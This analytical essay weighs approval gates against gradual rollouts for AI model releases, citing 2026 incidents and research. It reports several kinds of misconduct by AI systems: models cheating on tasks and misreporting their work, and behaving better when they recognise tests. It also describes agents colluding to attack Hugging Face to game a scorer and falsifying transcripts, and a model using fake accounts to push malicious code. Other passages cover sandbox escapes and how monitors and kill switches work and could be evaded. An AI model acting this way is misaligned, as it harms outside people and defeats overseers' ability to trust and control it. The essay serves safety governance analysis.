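Extra time and traffic do not reveal a problem that nobody measures, as OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update showed. A failure in a safety filter can be even harder to notice. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed. The people who benefit most from such a gap have no reason to report it, and the usual measures of a service may even improve, because users receive more answers and complain less about refusals.

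A metric can also fail because it relies on what the model says about its own work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the independent researcher peralice (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Fable 5.2 would cheat on tasks that offered an easy way to do so. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. The researcher at first thought the automated grader had flagged these runs by mistake, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but on closer reading found that Fable had misreported some of the numbers in its code, which hid what the solutions did. A customer who read only the model's summary would probably have accepted it.

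Labs can also read a model's reasoning to catch this kind of deception, and OpenAI's graders did so for all nine categories of misaligned conduct in the simulation study. But this check may be getting weaker, because OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

A lab can add a metric once it knows about a fault, as OpenAI did for flattery. To find faults that nobody has thought of, it needs people or programs that examine many conversations without a fixed list of problems to look for. OpenAI's audit is meant to do this, though it can only flag misbehaviour that a grader would recognise.

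### Models that recognise tests

Customers in a canary release use the model for real work, so its inputs contain few signs of a test. A model's ability to recognize tests mostly weakens the evidence that a lab collects earlier, when it decides whether to give the model to any customer. If the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, the lab may begin a rollout that it should have cancelled.

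Current models can recognise most standard tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it which came from tests. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of standard tests, but labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Many tests were recognisable from exam-style questions and other obvious features of their format. Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was undergoing an alignment test in 27% of one group of such tests and 1.2% of another.

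Other labs have seen the same thing. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a public test of web research and obtained the answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June a finding by the lab Neo Research that Chinese models had gone from recognising almost no tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

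For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the tools suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic did little to estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell whether Mythos 5.2 is more or less safe than its test results suggest.

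#### How recognition changes behaviour

In a small experiment, peralice gave models a task that invited cheating, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The researcher, who did the work in a couple of days, considers the results very tentative, partly because they come from a single task. If they hold up more widely, a lab could see a large improvement in its test scores while its customers see a much smaller one.

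Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found almost the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The gap was also largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. A model might ignore a warning, for example, because it has inferred that the test measures persistence.

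These results are compatible because the two studies used different models and tasks. Together they suggest that a model's behaviour depends on what it infers the tester wants, so a test can make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Both errors are serious, but only overestimating safety leads a lab to release a dangerous model.

It is also hard to tell whether a model that behaves better in tests has really improved. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. Newer Claude models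 behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagreed about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could explain the change, or the newer models may have noticed that they were being tested.

Both explanations predict the same test scores. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab's training has made a model safer or taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. Testing with realistic conversations, as OpenAI's simulation does, is the most promising response so far. But it works best for ordinary requests, and labs have few real conversations in which a model had the chance to do catastrophic harm.

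#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

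Their agreement rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, its successor may be more dangerous even if it does equally well on every alignment test. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) also wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the review questioned Anthropic's method but accepted its conclusion.

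The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

### What wide use can reveal

Supporters of early release reply that millions of users will find faults that no laboratory test would. METR (2026) gave this argument some weight in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, saying that the model's weeks of public use without a major incident made it more confident that the risk was low.

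The argument for releasing quickly is strongest for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million messages, a service that handles ten million messages a day has a 95% chance of seeing it within three days of a full release. A canary release to 1% of traffic would take 300 days to reach the same chance. This is a good reason to release quickly if the failure is a garbled answer, but not if it is an agent destroying a shared system, because the developer would discover the fault only after the damage was done.

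Wide use also reduces the problem of models recognizing tests, because customers give a model real work. If a model often cheats when it infers that nobody is testing it, wide use will produce many examples. Someone still has to notice the cheating, however, and customers usually see only the finished work. A model may also infer that it might be monitored in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 0.12% of real conversations, far less often than in most tests.

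When no metric records a failure, a gradual rollout can expose it only if users can see the fault and dislike it. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days of the full release, and complaints led Anthropic to find the infrastructure faults of summer 2025. Users are much less likely to report a false statement that they believe or a missing filter that they never needed.

The reply is weakest for delayed failures. If the delay varies, a larger group of users may include a few early cases, but a harm that always takes 30 days to develop will not appear sooner because more people have the model. If a lab releases the model to everyone at the start, everyone will have been exposed by the time the first cases appear. A lab that suspects a delayed harm would learn almost as much by leaving the model with a small group for longer, though other users would have to wait for it.

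## Harm during training and internal use

A new model runs many times in training and tests, and then a lab's own staff usually try it before any customer does. The case for light approval assumes that nothing serious happens before customers get the model, a period that canary releases and rollbacks do not cover.

Most software is harmless before release because an unreleased program can reach very little and does nothing until someone runs it. A test copy of an online shop, for example, contains no code for finding real customers. There are exceptions, such as software that controls heavy machinery during a test, but the engineers know about the danger because they connected the machinery themselves.

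A model that acts through tools can do harm well before release. During reinforcement learning it attempts tasks repeatedly, and if those tasks involve running code or searching the web, it is already taking real actions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have finished their safety and alignment training, so the model may be acting with few restraints. Evaluations can be riskier still, because testers often reduce a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. Once staff start using the model, it may work with the lab's own code and internal systems.

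Training and evaluation also involve enough runs for very rare failures to happen. OpenAI had billions of runs to search when it looked for the Medicare breach. A failure that occurs once in ten million runs would occur about 200 times in two billion.

Other labs have had such incidents too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that a Meta model still in development hacked an outside system after a testing company mistakenly left it with internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the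 practices for managing them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with tens of thousands of agents. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

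These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR researchers and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. An agent set up the main message board on the evening of July 8, and agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by the end of July 13. The attack began on Saturday, July 11, and by that afternoon most of the agents then using the board had joined in. It wound down the next day after many of the agents' runs stopped, for reasons METR could not establish.

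OpenAI therefore had more than two days between the first messages and the attack to stop the test. But its monitoring at the time did not cover every training and evaluation run in which a model used tools.

The agents apparently wanted a passing score. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete because of an oversight in the test, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but still joined it. They were also trying to get past a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built into the scoring.

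OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. After later tests, it concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If that is right, the models were more dangerous inside the lab than they would have been in public use with those safeguards. Canary releases are designed on the assumption that the danger begins when customers get access.

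METR's account has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data missed a small fraction of the activity. They did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted. These limits cast little doubt on the overall scale of the attack, but the exact counts are estimates.

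Two of METR's findings matter for making such tests safer. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified records of what an agent had done. Each falsification was small, but a lab reconstructing an accident from transcripts cannot assume they are accurate. The agents also helped each other, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Calculations like the rule of three treat failures as independent, but here one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did.

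### The pauses in training

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that labs' policies typically schedule evaluations during training, as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. OpenAI already had some rules for models in development, but it required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, a rating it had not yet given to any model.

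After the attack, OpenAI began making decisions earlier. It first stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

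Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any part of AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but that the attack had shown how urgent they were. Its other stated reason was early evidence about the cyber capabilities of Astra, which took no part in the attack.

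OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

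The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A research job that needs 1,000 chips to run its model would therefore need about 200 more for monitoring, although the amount varies widely between jobs. This is enough that a lab might be tempted to monitor only some of its work, as OpenAI did before July.

Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. In one, agents found developer keys for accessing Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without instructions to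 do so. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

The known damage was slight, so the pause suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to stop. But the agents had acted months earlier, so a pause in September could only prevent a repeat. OpenAI promised to resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again as AI develops.

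### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI proposed a gate for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the idea to safety-critical industries. OpenAI applies the idea before deployment, to the training process.

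The Chinese financial journalist 卜 describes the proposed procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The case must cover how training discourages misbehaviour and how the lab contains and monitors the model. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

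Even after approval, a run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that invalidates the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The lab must keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, a sensible requirement after the falsified transcripts in July. The leaders of a training run are accountable for its safety case, and their performance reviews reflect this.

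OpenAI's guidelines are much closer to a phase gate than its tests before the GPT-4o update were. They specify the evidence and who decides, and a single reviewer's objection is enough to stop a run. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, which was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the rigour of aviation and nuclear power is hard to match because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 1% chance of trying to attack an outside system during a training run, containment fails in 1% of such attempts, and monitoring misses 10% of the escapes. The chance of an unstopped attack is then 1 in 100,000. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be better at avoiding monitors. If monitoring missed half of the escapes, the chance would be 1 in 20,000.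 Labs have no accident record they could use to determine which figure is right.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing safety case, even in theory, for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects reviewers under heavy pressure to approve to fall back on unprincipled judgements, so that companies continue dangerously with the reviewers' approval. The objection is serious, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows that it can apply even in an industry with detailed standards. Still, a written safety case gives dissenters a specific argument to challenge, and a lab without one would also have to rely on judgement.

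Westover also argues that gates on deployment act too late. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this by moving the decision into training. It does less to address Westover's concern that someone could steal a lab's research ideas and use them elsewhere, even if the lab never builds a dangerous model.

A dissent report is useful only if its writer feels free to object. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for what it called a breach of trust, which they dispute. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a stake in the dispute, but such fear would weaken dissent reporting whatever the reason for the dismissals.

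David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned around the same time. He called for rigour like that of a nuclear plant and blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thinks rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

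### Three stages and a way to stop

By October 23, OpenAI had described stronger defences for resuming frontier training. It had built offline environments for training and evaluation, then used its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways out of isolated machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Finding these weaknesses in a deliberate exercise was much better than finding them during an ordinary training run, but the weaknesses show how hard it is to contain a model that is good at hacking.

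In November, OpenAI divided its safeguards into three stages:

- During research, it keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed environments for running them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.
- For internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour.
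- For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

The alignment test at the second stage can serve as a gate between researchers and the rest of the staff if a model that fails it stays in the sandbox. Such a test needs regular revision, as OpenAI had learned in early summer. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, it saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It paused access and used the failures to design new tests. The staff had served as a canary group, and the method worked in that they found the problems before customers did. But employees are a risky choice of first users if the model can reach the lab's most sensitive systems through their accounts.

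OpenAI built a central system that tracks every use of a model across its research computers so that it can halt research jobs. When monitoring or a member of staff orders a stop, the system marks the job as cancelled, and the servers reject the job's next request to run the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the delay occurs because the servers store permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. If the control system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers reject all requests until it is working again.

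This is the kind of kill switch that Knight Capital lacked. But the 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop. If an alert takes the full 30 minutes to arrive and staff take their full 30 minutes to assess it, an agent could act for about an hour before it stops. At the average rate on the ExploitGym message board, agents would exchange more than 500 messages and files in that time. Automatic pauses should speed up many responses, but even an immediate stop would not undo what an agent had already done.

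### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

Anthropic deals with internal use mainly through its Risk Reports, which cover some internal models. But the reports come out every three to six months, so they cannot act as a gate before staff first use each new model.

In 2025, Anthropic planned something closer to a safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes its commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. The company has since moved away from fixed commitments of this kind, for example by withdrawing its pledge to pause.

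When OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Anthropic could reply that those tests were misconfigured and lacked its normal protections, but this was largely true of OpenAI's agents in July as well. A lab's early gates need to cover precisely the situations where the usual safeguards are missing.

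Under Google DeepMind's 2025 plans, when a model reached an alert threshold, corporate governance bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve a response. Google DeepMind also said in 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automated AI research. These reviews are a true gate before some internal use, but they cover less than OpenAI's September guidelines, which apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run.

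OpenAI now publishes more operational detail than its rivals, including response times and the cost of monitoring, but it also had more to explain after July. Publishing such detail helps outsiders check a company's promises, but it is weak evidence that the company's practice is safer.

### The cost to safety research

Gates early in development can also delay the research that makes models safer. Alignment researchers need access to a new model to learn how it misbehaves, and engineers need to test monitoring systems on the model they will be used on. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August many of Astra's research jobs had still not moved to secure environments. Strong models can also improve security. OpenAI expects them to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and it used its strongest ones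 to find weaknesses in its new containment, which it could not have done if a gate had kept everyone from using them.

OpenAI responded mainly by changing the order of its work. It moved safety and alignment jobs to the secure environments first, and continued smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour while the largest run was on hold. With this kind of gate, a developer can do the research needed for approval under tighter controls, much as NASA lets a project correct its deficiencies before trying again.

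Exempting safety research from the gates altogether would be a mistake, because the Hugging Face attack grew out of a test meant to measure risk. Weak containment also makes such research less reliable. A test cannot show what an agent can do alone if hundreds of agents are working together on ways to cheat. Some of the time a lab spends on secure environments therefore improves its safety research, though the research still takes longer to finish and monitoring uses computing power that researchers could have used for experiments.

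Delay is harder for a lab to accept when its rivals do not share it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI said that pausing training and evaluation had put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI proposed that all labs should have to show adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. The rule would delay every lab that followed it and give safety researchers more time before a competitor pushed their lab to move faster. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or what a lab would have to show to pass it.

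## Choosing a gate or a gradual release for a given change

If every change had to pass the same gate, a one-line edit to a prompt would wait as long as a new model. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, sorts decisions into two kinds in his letter to shareholders for 2015, quoted in FS's *Unconventional and Determined* (2024). He describes some as one-way doors, which have serious consequences and are nearly impossible to reverse, and says a company should make these decisions slowly and after wide consultation. He calls most decisions two-way doors and says "high judgment individuals or small groups" can and should make them quickly.

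Bezos was mainly warning against slowness. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), he described "one-size-fits-all" decision-making as a common trap for large companies. In the following year's letter, published on Amazon's website, he asked of reversible decisions, "so what if you're wrong?" He discussed the opposite mistake, making irreversible decisions lightly, only in a footnote to the 2015 letter. He wrote that companies that do this habitually go extinct before they get large, and admitted that this left some survivorship bias, since the large companies he could study had avoided the mistake.

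### Two questions about a change

Bezos's rule depends on whether a company can reverse its decision. CrowdStrike reversed its decision in 78 minutes, yet its customers spent more than a week on repairs. Bezos's successor, Andy Jassy, gives a better definition in a more recent Amazon shareholder letter, where a two-way door is a decision that a company can reverse with few or no consequences.

The rule also takes for granted that someone will notice the mistake. Anthropic could presumably have closed the gap in its chemical and biological filters soon after finding it, but the gap went unnoticed for eleven months. A lab choosing between a gate and a gradual release therefore needs to ask two questions about a change:

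1. Would it see a failure in time?
2. Could it undo the effects?

"In time" means before a fault does much harm that the lab cannot undo. That may mean within a month for a fault that makes answers slightly too long, but in under a minute if an attacker needs only one answer.

If the lab would see a failure and could undo its effects, gradual release is better, because real use tests a change more thoroughly than a meeting does. If it could do neither, it needs a gate. If it would see the failure but could not undo the effects, it has to stop the harmful action beforehand, for example by making an agent ask for permission. If it could undo the effects but would not see the failure, it should first improve its measurements and run the canary for longer. A review board would help less here because it would rely on the same measurements.

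### Five changes at an AI lab

| Change | Would the lab see a failure in time? | Could it undo the effects? | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt edit | Usually | Almost entirely | Automated tests, then gradual release |
| Looser safety-filter threshold | Often not | Not once a dangerous answer is out | Review before release |
| Further training of a deployed model | Only if it measures the right behaviour | Mostly | Approval of the model's behaviour, then a slow rollout |
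| More capable model on the lab's servers | Ordinary faults yes, misuse often not | Partly | Gate, then vetted access, then wider release |
| Published weights | Yes or no, it could not act | No | Gate |

The amounts in the following examples are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. A review is worth its cost when:

p × c × L > C

Here p is the chance that the change is faulty, c is the share of faulty changes that the review stops, L is the loss if a faulty change goes out, and C is the cost of the review, including delay. The same calculation gave the $6,000 break-even point for the online shop's change advisory board.

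Suppose a lab edits its chatbot's system prompt to make answers shorter, one such edit in ten is faulty, and a $1,000 review would catch half of the faulty ones. The review is worth its cost only if a faulty edit would lose the lab more than $20,000. If a faulty edit would lose $10,000 a day with every customer exposed, a two-day canary release to 1% of traffic would lose $200, so the lab should skip the review. But if the canary missed the fault and every customer had the edit for four days, the loss would be $40,000. Better automated tests are probably a cheaper remedy than a review. Anthropic found its harmful instruction to Claude Code by removing lines from the prompt one at a time, which a lab can also do before release. An edit that lets an agent send email without asking needs a proper review, however short the edit is, because a sent email can't be undone.

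Many safety filters score each request and block those above a set threshold. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. The filter blocks 95 of these and wrongly blocks 10,000 harmless requests. With a looser threshold, it would block 90 dangerous requests and 5,000 harmless ones. Complaints about refusals would fall by half, but the lab's usual charts would not show the five extra dangerous answers a day.

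A gate takes little effort here because the lab can try both thresholds on recorded traffic and on, say, 1,000 dangerous prompts written by experts. About 50 more of those prompts would get through at the looser setting. A named person should decide whether helping 5,000 people a day justifies that. The lab should be able to tighten the filter during an attack without waiting for a meeting, because wrongly refused users will complain at once and the lab can return to the approved setting.

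**Further training of a deployed model.** The flattering GPT-4o update took about a day to roll back, so most of the difficulty was in noticing the fault. To detect a rise in flattering replies from 5% to 8%, graders need to read about 1,060 conversations from each version, by the formula for canary sizes. A canary of 0.1% of ChatGPT's users would supply that many within hours. Knowing to look for flattery is harder. A lab should therefore have someone approve the behaviour it has tested, then hold the rollout at a small share of users while people read conversations without a fixed list of faults to look for.

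Suppose a lab wants to release a more capable model that runs on its own servers, and there is a 1-in-200 chance that the model makes possible an attack costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $50 million. A two-week review costs the lab $20 million in lost sales, so it is worthwhile only if it would prevent at least 40% of the expected loss, which would be difficult with current tests. But reviewers can also limit the release to vetted users at first. If this avoids half of the expected loss, the review is worth $25 million even if they never reject a model.

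In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 to run more safety tests. It trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It found that even this version stayed below its High threshold, and published the models in August. This was the right kind of test because it examined what an attacker could turn the model into.

A lab can also serve a model for some months before publishing its weights. At ten million messages a day, six months without a serious failure would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, by the rule of three, at about 1 in 600 million messages. That bound would apply only to the filtered service and the ways people used it, and would be little evidence about copies that other people had retrained.

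### When tests cannot reveal the failure

Reviewers at a gate decide from test evidence, so they will miss a failure that tests cannot reveal. For such a failure, c in the formula is zero, and the review delays the release without preventing the failure.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) raises this problem for safety cases. It notes that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and that current methods struggle to capture AI hazards in detail. Relying on safety cases may therefore create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with severe effects. If staff then watched an approved model less closely, the gate could leave the lab worse off than it would be without one.

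The objection is largely correct for faults that leave no trace before release. But in some of the best-known failures, including the GPT-4o update, the 737 MAX crashes and Challenger's last flight, someone had evidence of the fault beforehand and discounted it or did not pass it on. A reviewer with no stake in the launch date might have weighed that evidence differently, but would have needed to receive it, and in Boeing's case the FAA did not.

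A gate also adds time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed minimum period of testing before a lab's staff may use a new model for other work, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90. If testers would take 30 days on average to find a particular fault, with the same chance of finding it each day, they have a 28% chance of finding it within ten days and a 95% chance within 90. Extra days do not help if the tests can never reveal the fault. A fixed period also has the advantage that a team gains nothing by declaring its tests finished early. annawang expects more capable models to need longer waits, because problems involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents are harder to bring out quickly.

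Requiring a team to write an argument can show the limits of its tests. A team that reports finding no dangerous behaviour has to explain why its tests would have found any, and a critic can then ask whether the model recognised that it was being tested. This partly answers Ziosi and colleagues' worry, but only if the argument also lists what nobody tested.

A gate holds a model back by default, which matters when the evidence is unclear, as it was for Astra in August 2026. Applied strictly, this default would stop every release, since no test can exclude every danger. Reviewers therefore have to accept some untested risk. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers should leave a safety margin for this risk, covering gaps in the tests, safeguards that fail and abilities that emerge later. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often omit this margin when they apply their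 own thresholds.

### Flight tests, rockets and high-risk software changes

Aviation combines its gates with gradual steps. Test pilots gradually explore an aircraft's flight envelope, which is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can safely fly. On the Boeing 787's first flight, in December 2009, the crew flew at about 180 knots, less than half the aircraft's cruising speed.

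Some of the most dangerous steps are tests for flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the passing air and can tear off a wing within seconds. At each speed, the crew sets the wings vibrating slightly, and engineers measure the damping, or how quickly the vibration dies away. If the damping is 6% at 300 knots, 4% at 340 and 2% at 380, a straight line through these points reaches zero at 420 knots, where flutter would begin. Because aircraft can lose damping more suddenly than this, the crew raises the speed in smaller increments as the margin shrinks.

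Each of these steps makes the conditions harsher, whereas each step of a staged rollout exposes more people. Passengers flew on the 787 only after the FAA certified it in August 2011. An AI lab could expand an agent's permissions in the same way, first letting it read files, then edit copies, and only later change a live system. But flutter engineers can measure a quantity that usually falls before failure. Labs seldom have such a warning, so they know less about how close the next step is to the limit.

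SpaceX goes further and learns from flights that fail. It launched its first full Starship rocket in April 2023 with nobody on board, and lost it about four minutes later. The engines blasted debris from the launch pad, and the self-destruct system took much longer than intended to break up the rocket. The FAA's accident investigation listed 63 corrective actions. Although SpaceX experiments rapidly, it had to pass a gate between flights, because it could not launch again until the FAA authorised the second flight in November.

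The method also depends on keeping people out of the way. In January 2025 another Starship broke up in flight and scattered debris around the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to change course. The rules were stricter when people would be on board. Before astronauts could fly on the Falcon 9, SpaceX's smaller rocket, NASA wanted SpaceX to fly the final design seven times without significant changes.

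Software teams start from fast releases, where aviation starts from gates, but they too are advised to match review to risk. DORA lists "treating all changes equally" as a common mistake in change approval, because reviewers who must examine everything cannot concentrate on the changes that need it. It suggests that companies separately measure the percentage of low-, medium- and high-risk changes that need manual approval. A company that followed this advice would have a fast pipeline for most changes and something like a gate for a few, as Etsy did with its payment systems.

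### What delay costs

The $20 million cost of reviewing the more capable model covered only the lab's lost sales. Suppose the model would also help defenders repair 500 security flaws a week, in time to prevent an average loss of $40,000 per flaw. A two-week delay would then cost other people $40 million. The total cost of $60 million is more than the $50 million expected loss from an attack, so even a perfect review would not be worth it.

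Vetted access can change that result. If chosen defenders use the model during the review and do 80% of the repairs, the cost to others falls to $8 million and the total to $28 million. The review is then worth its cost if it prevents at least 56% of the expected loss. Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws through such early access. But small organisations with few security staff may be the last to get through vetting, and they may need the help most.

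Gates can also hold up safety fixes, which could prolong the harm that the gates are meant to prevent. annawang's proposal therefore lets an outside auditor release one named version early during an emergency, such as when a developer has just trained a model that can counter one already doing damage. The standards body or legislature would then have to confirm or revoke the exception.

The main drawback of waiting, for a lab, is that its rivals may not wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely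 more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

A pause may gain the public much less time than the lab gives up. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland, a forecaster, thinks this is slightly too low, but it still suggests that a pause should be judged less by how much it hurts the company than by whether the lab uses the time to make the model safer.

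### Proposals for combining the two methods

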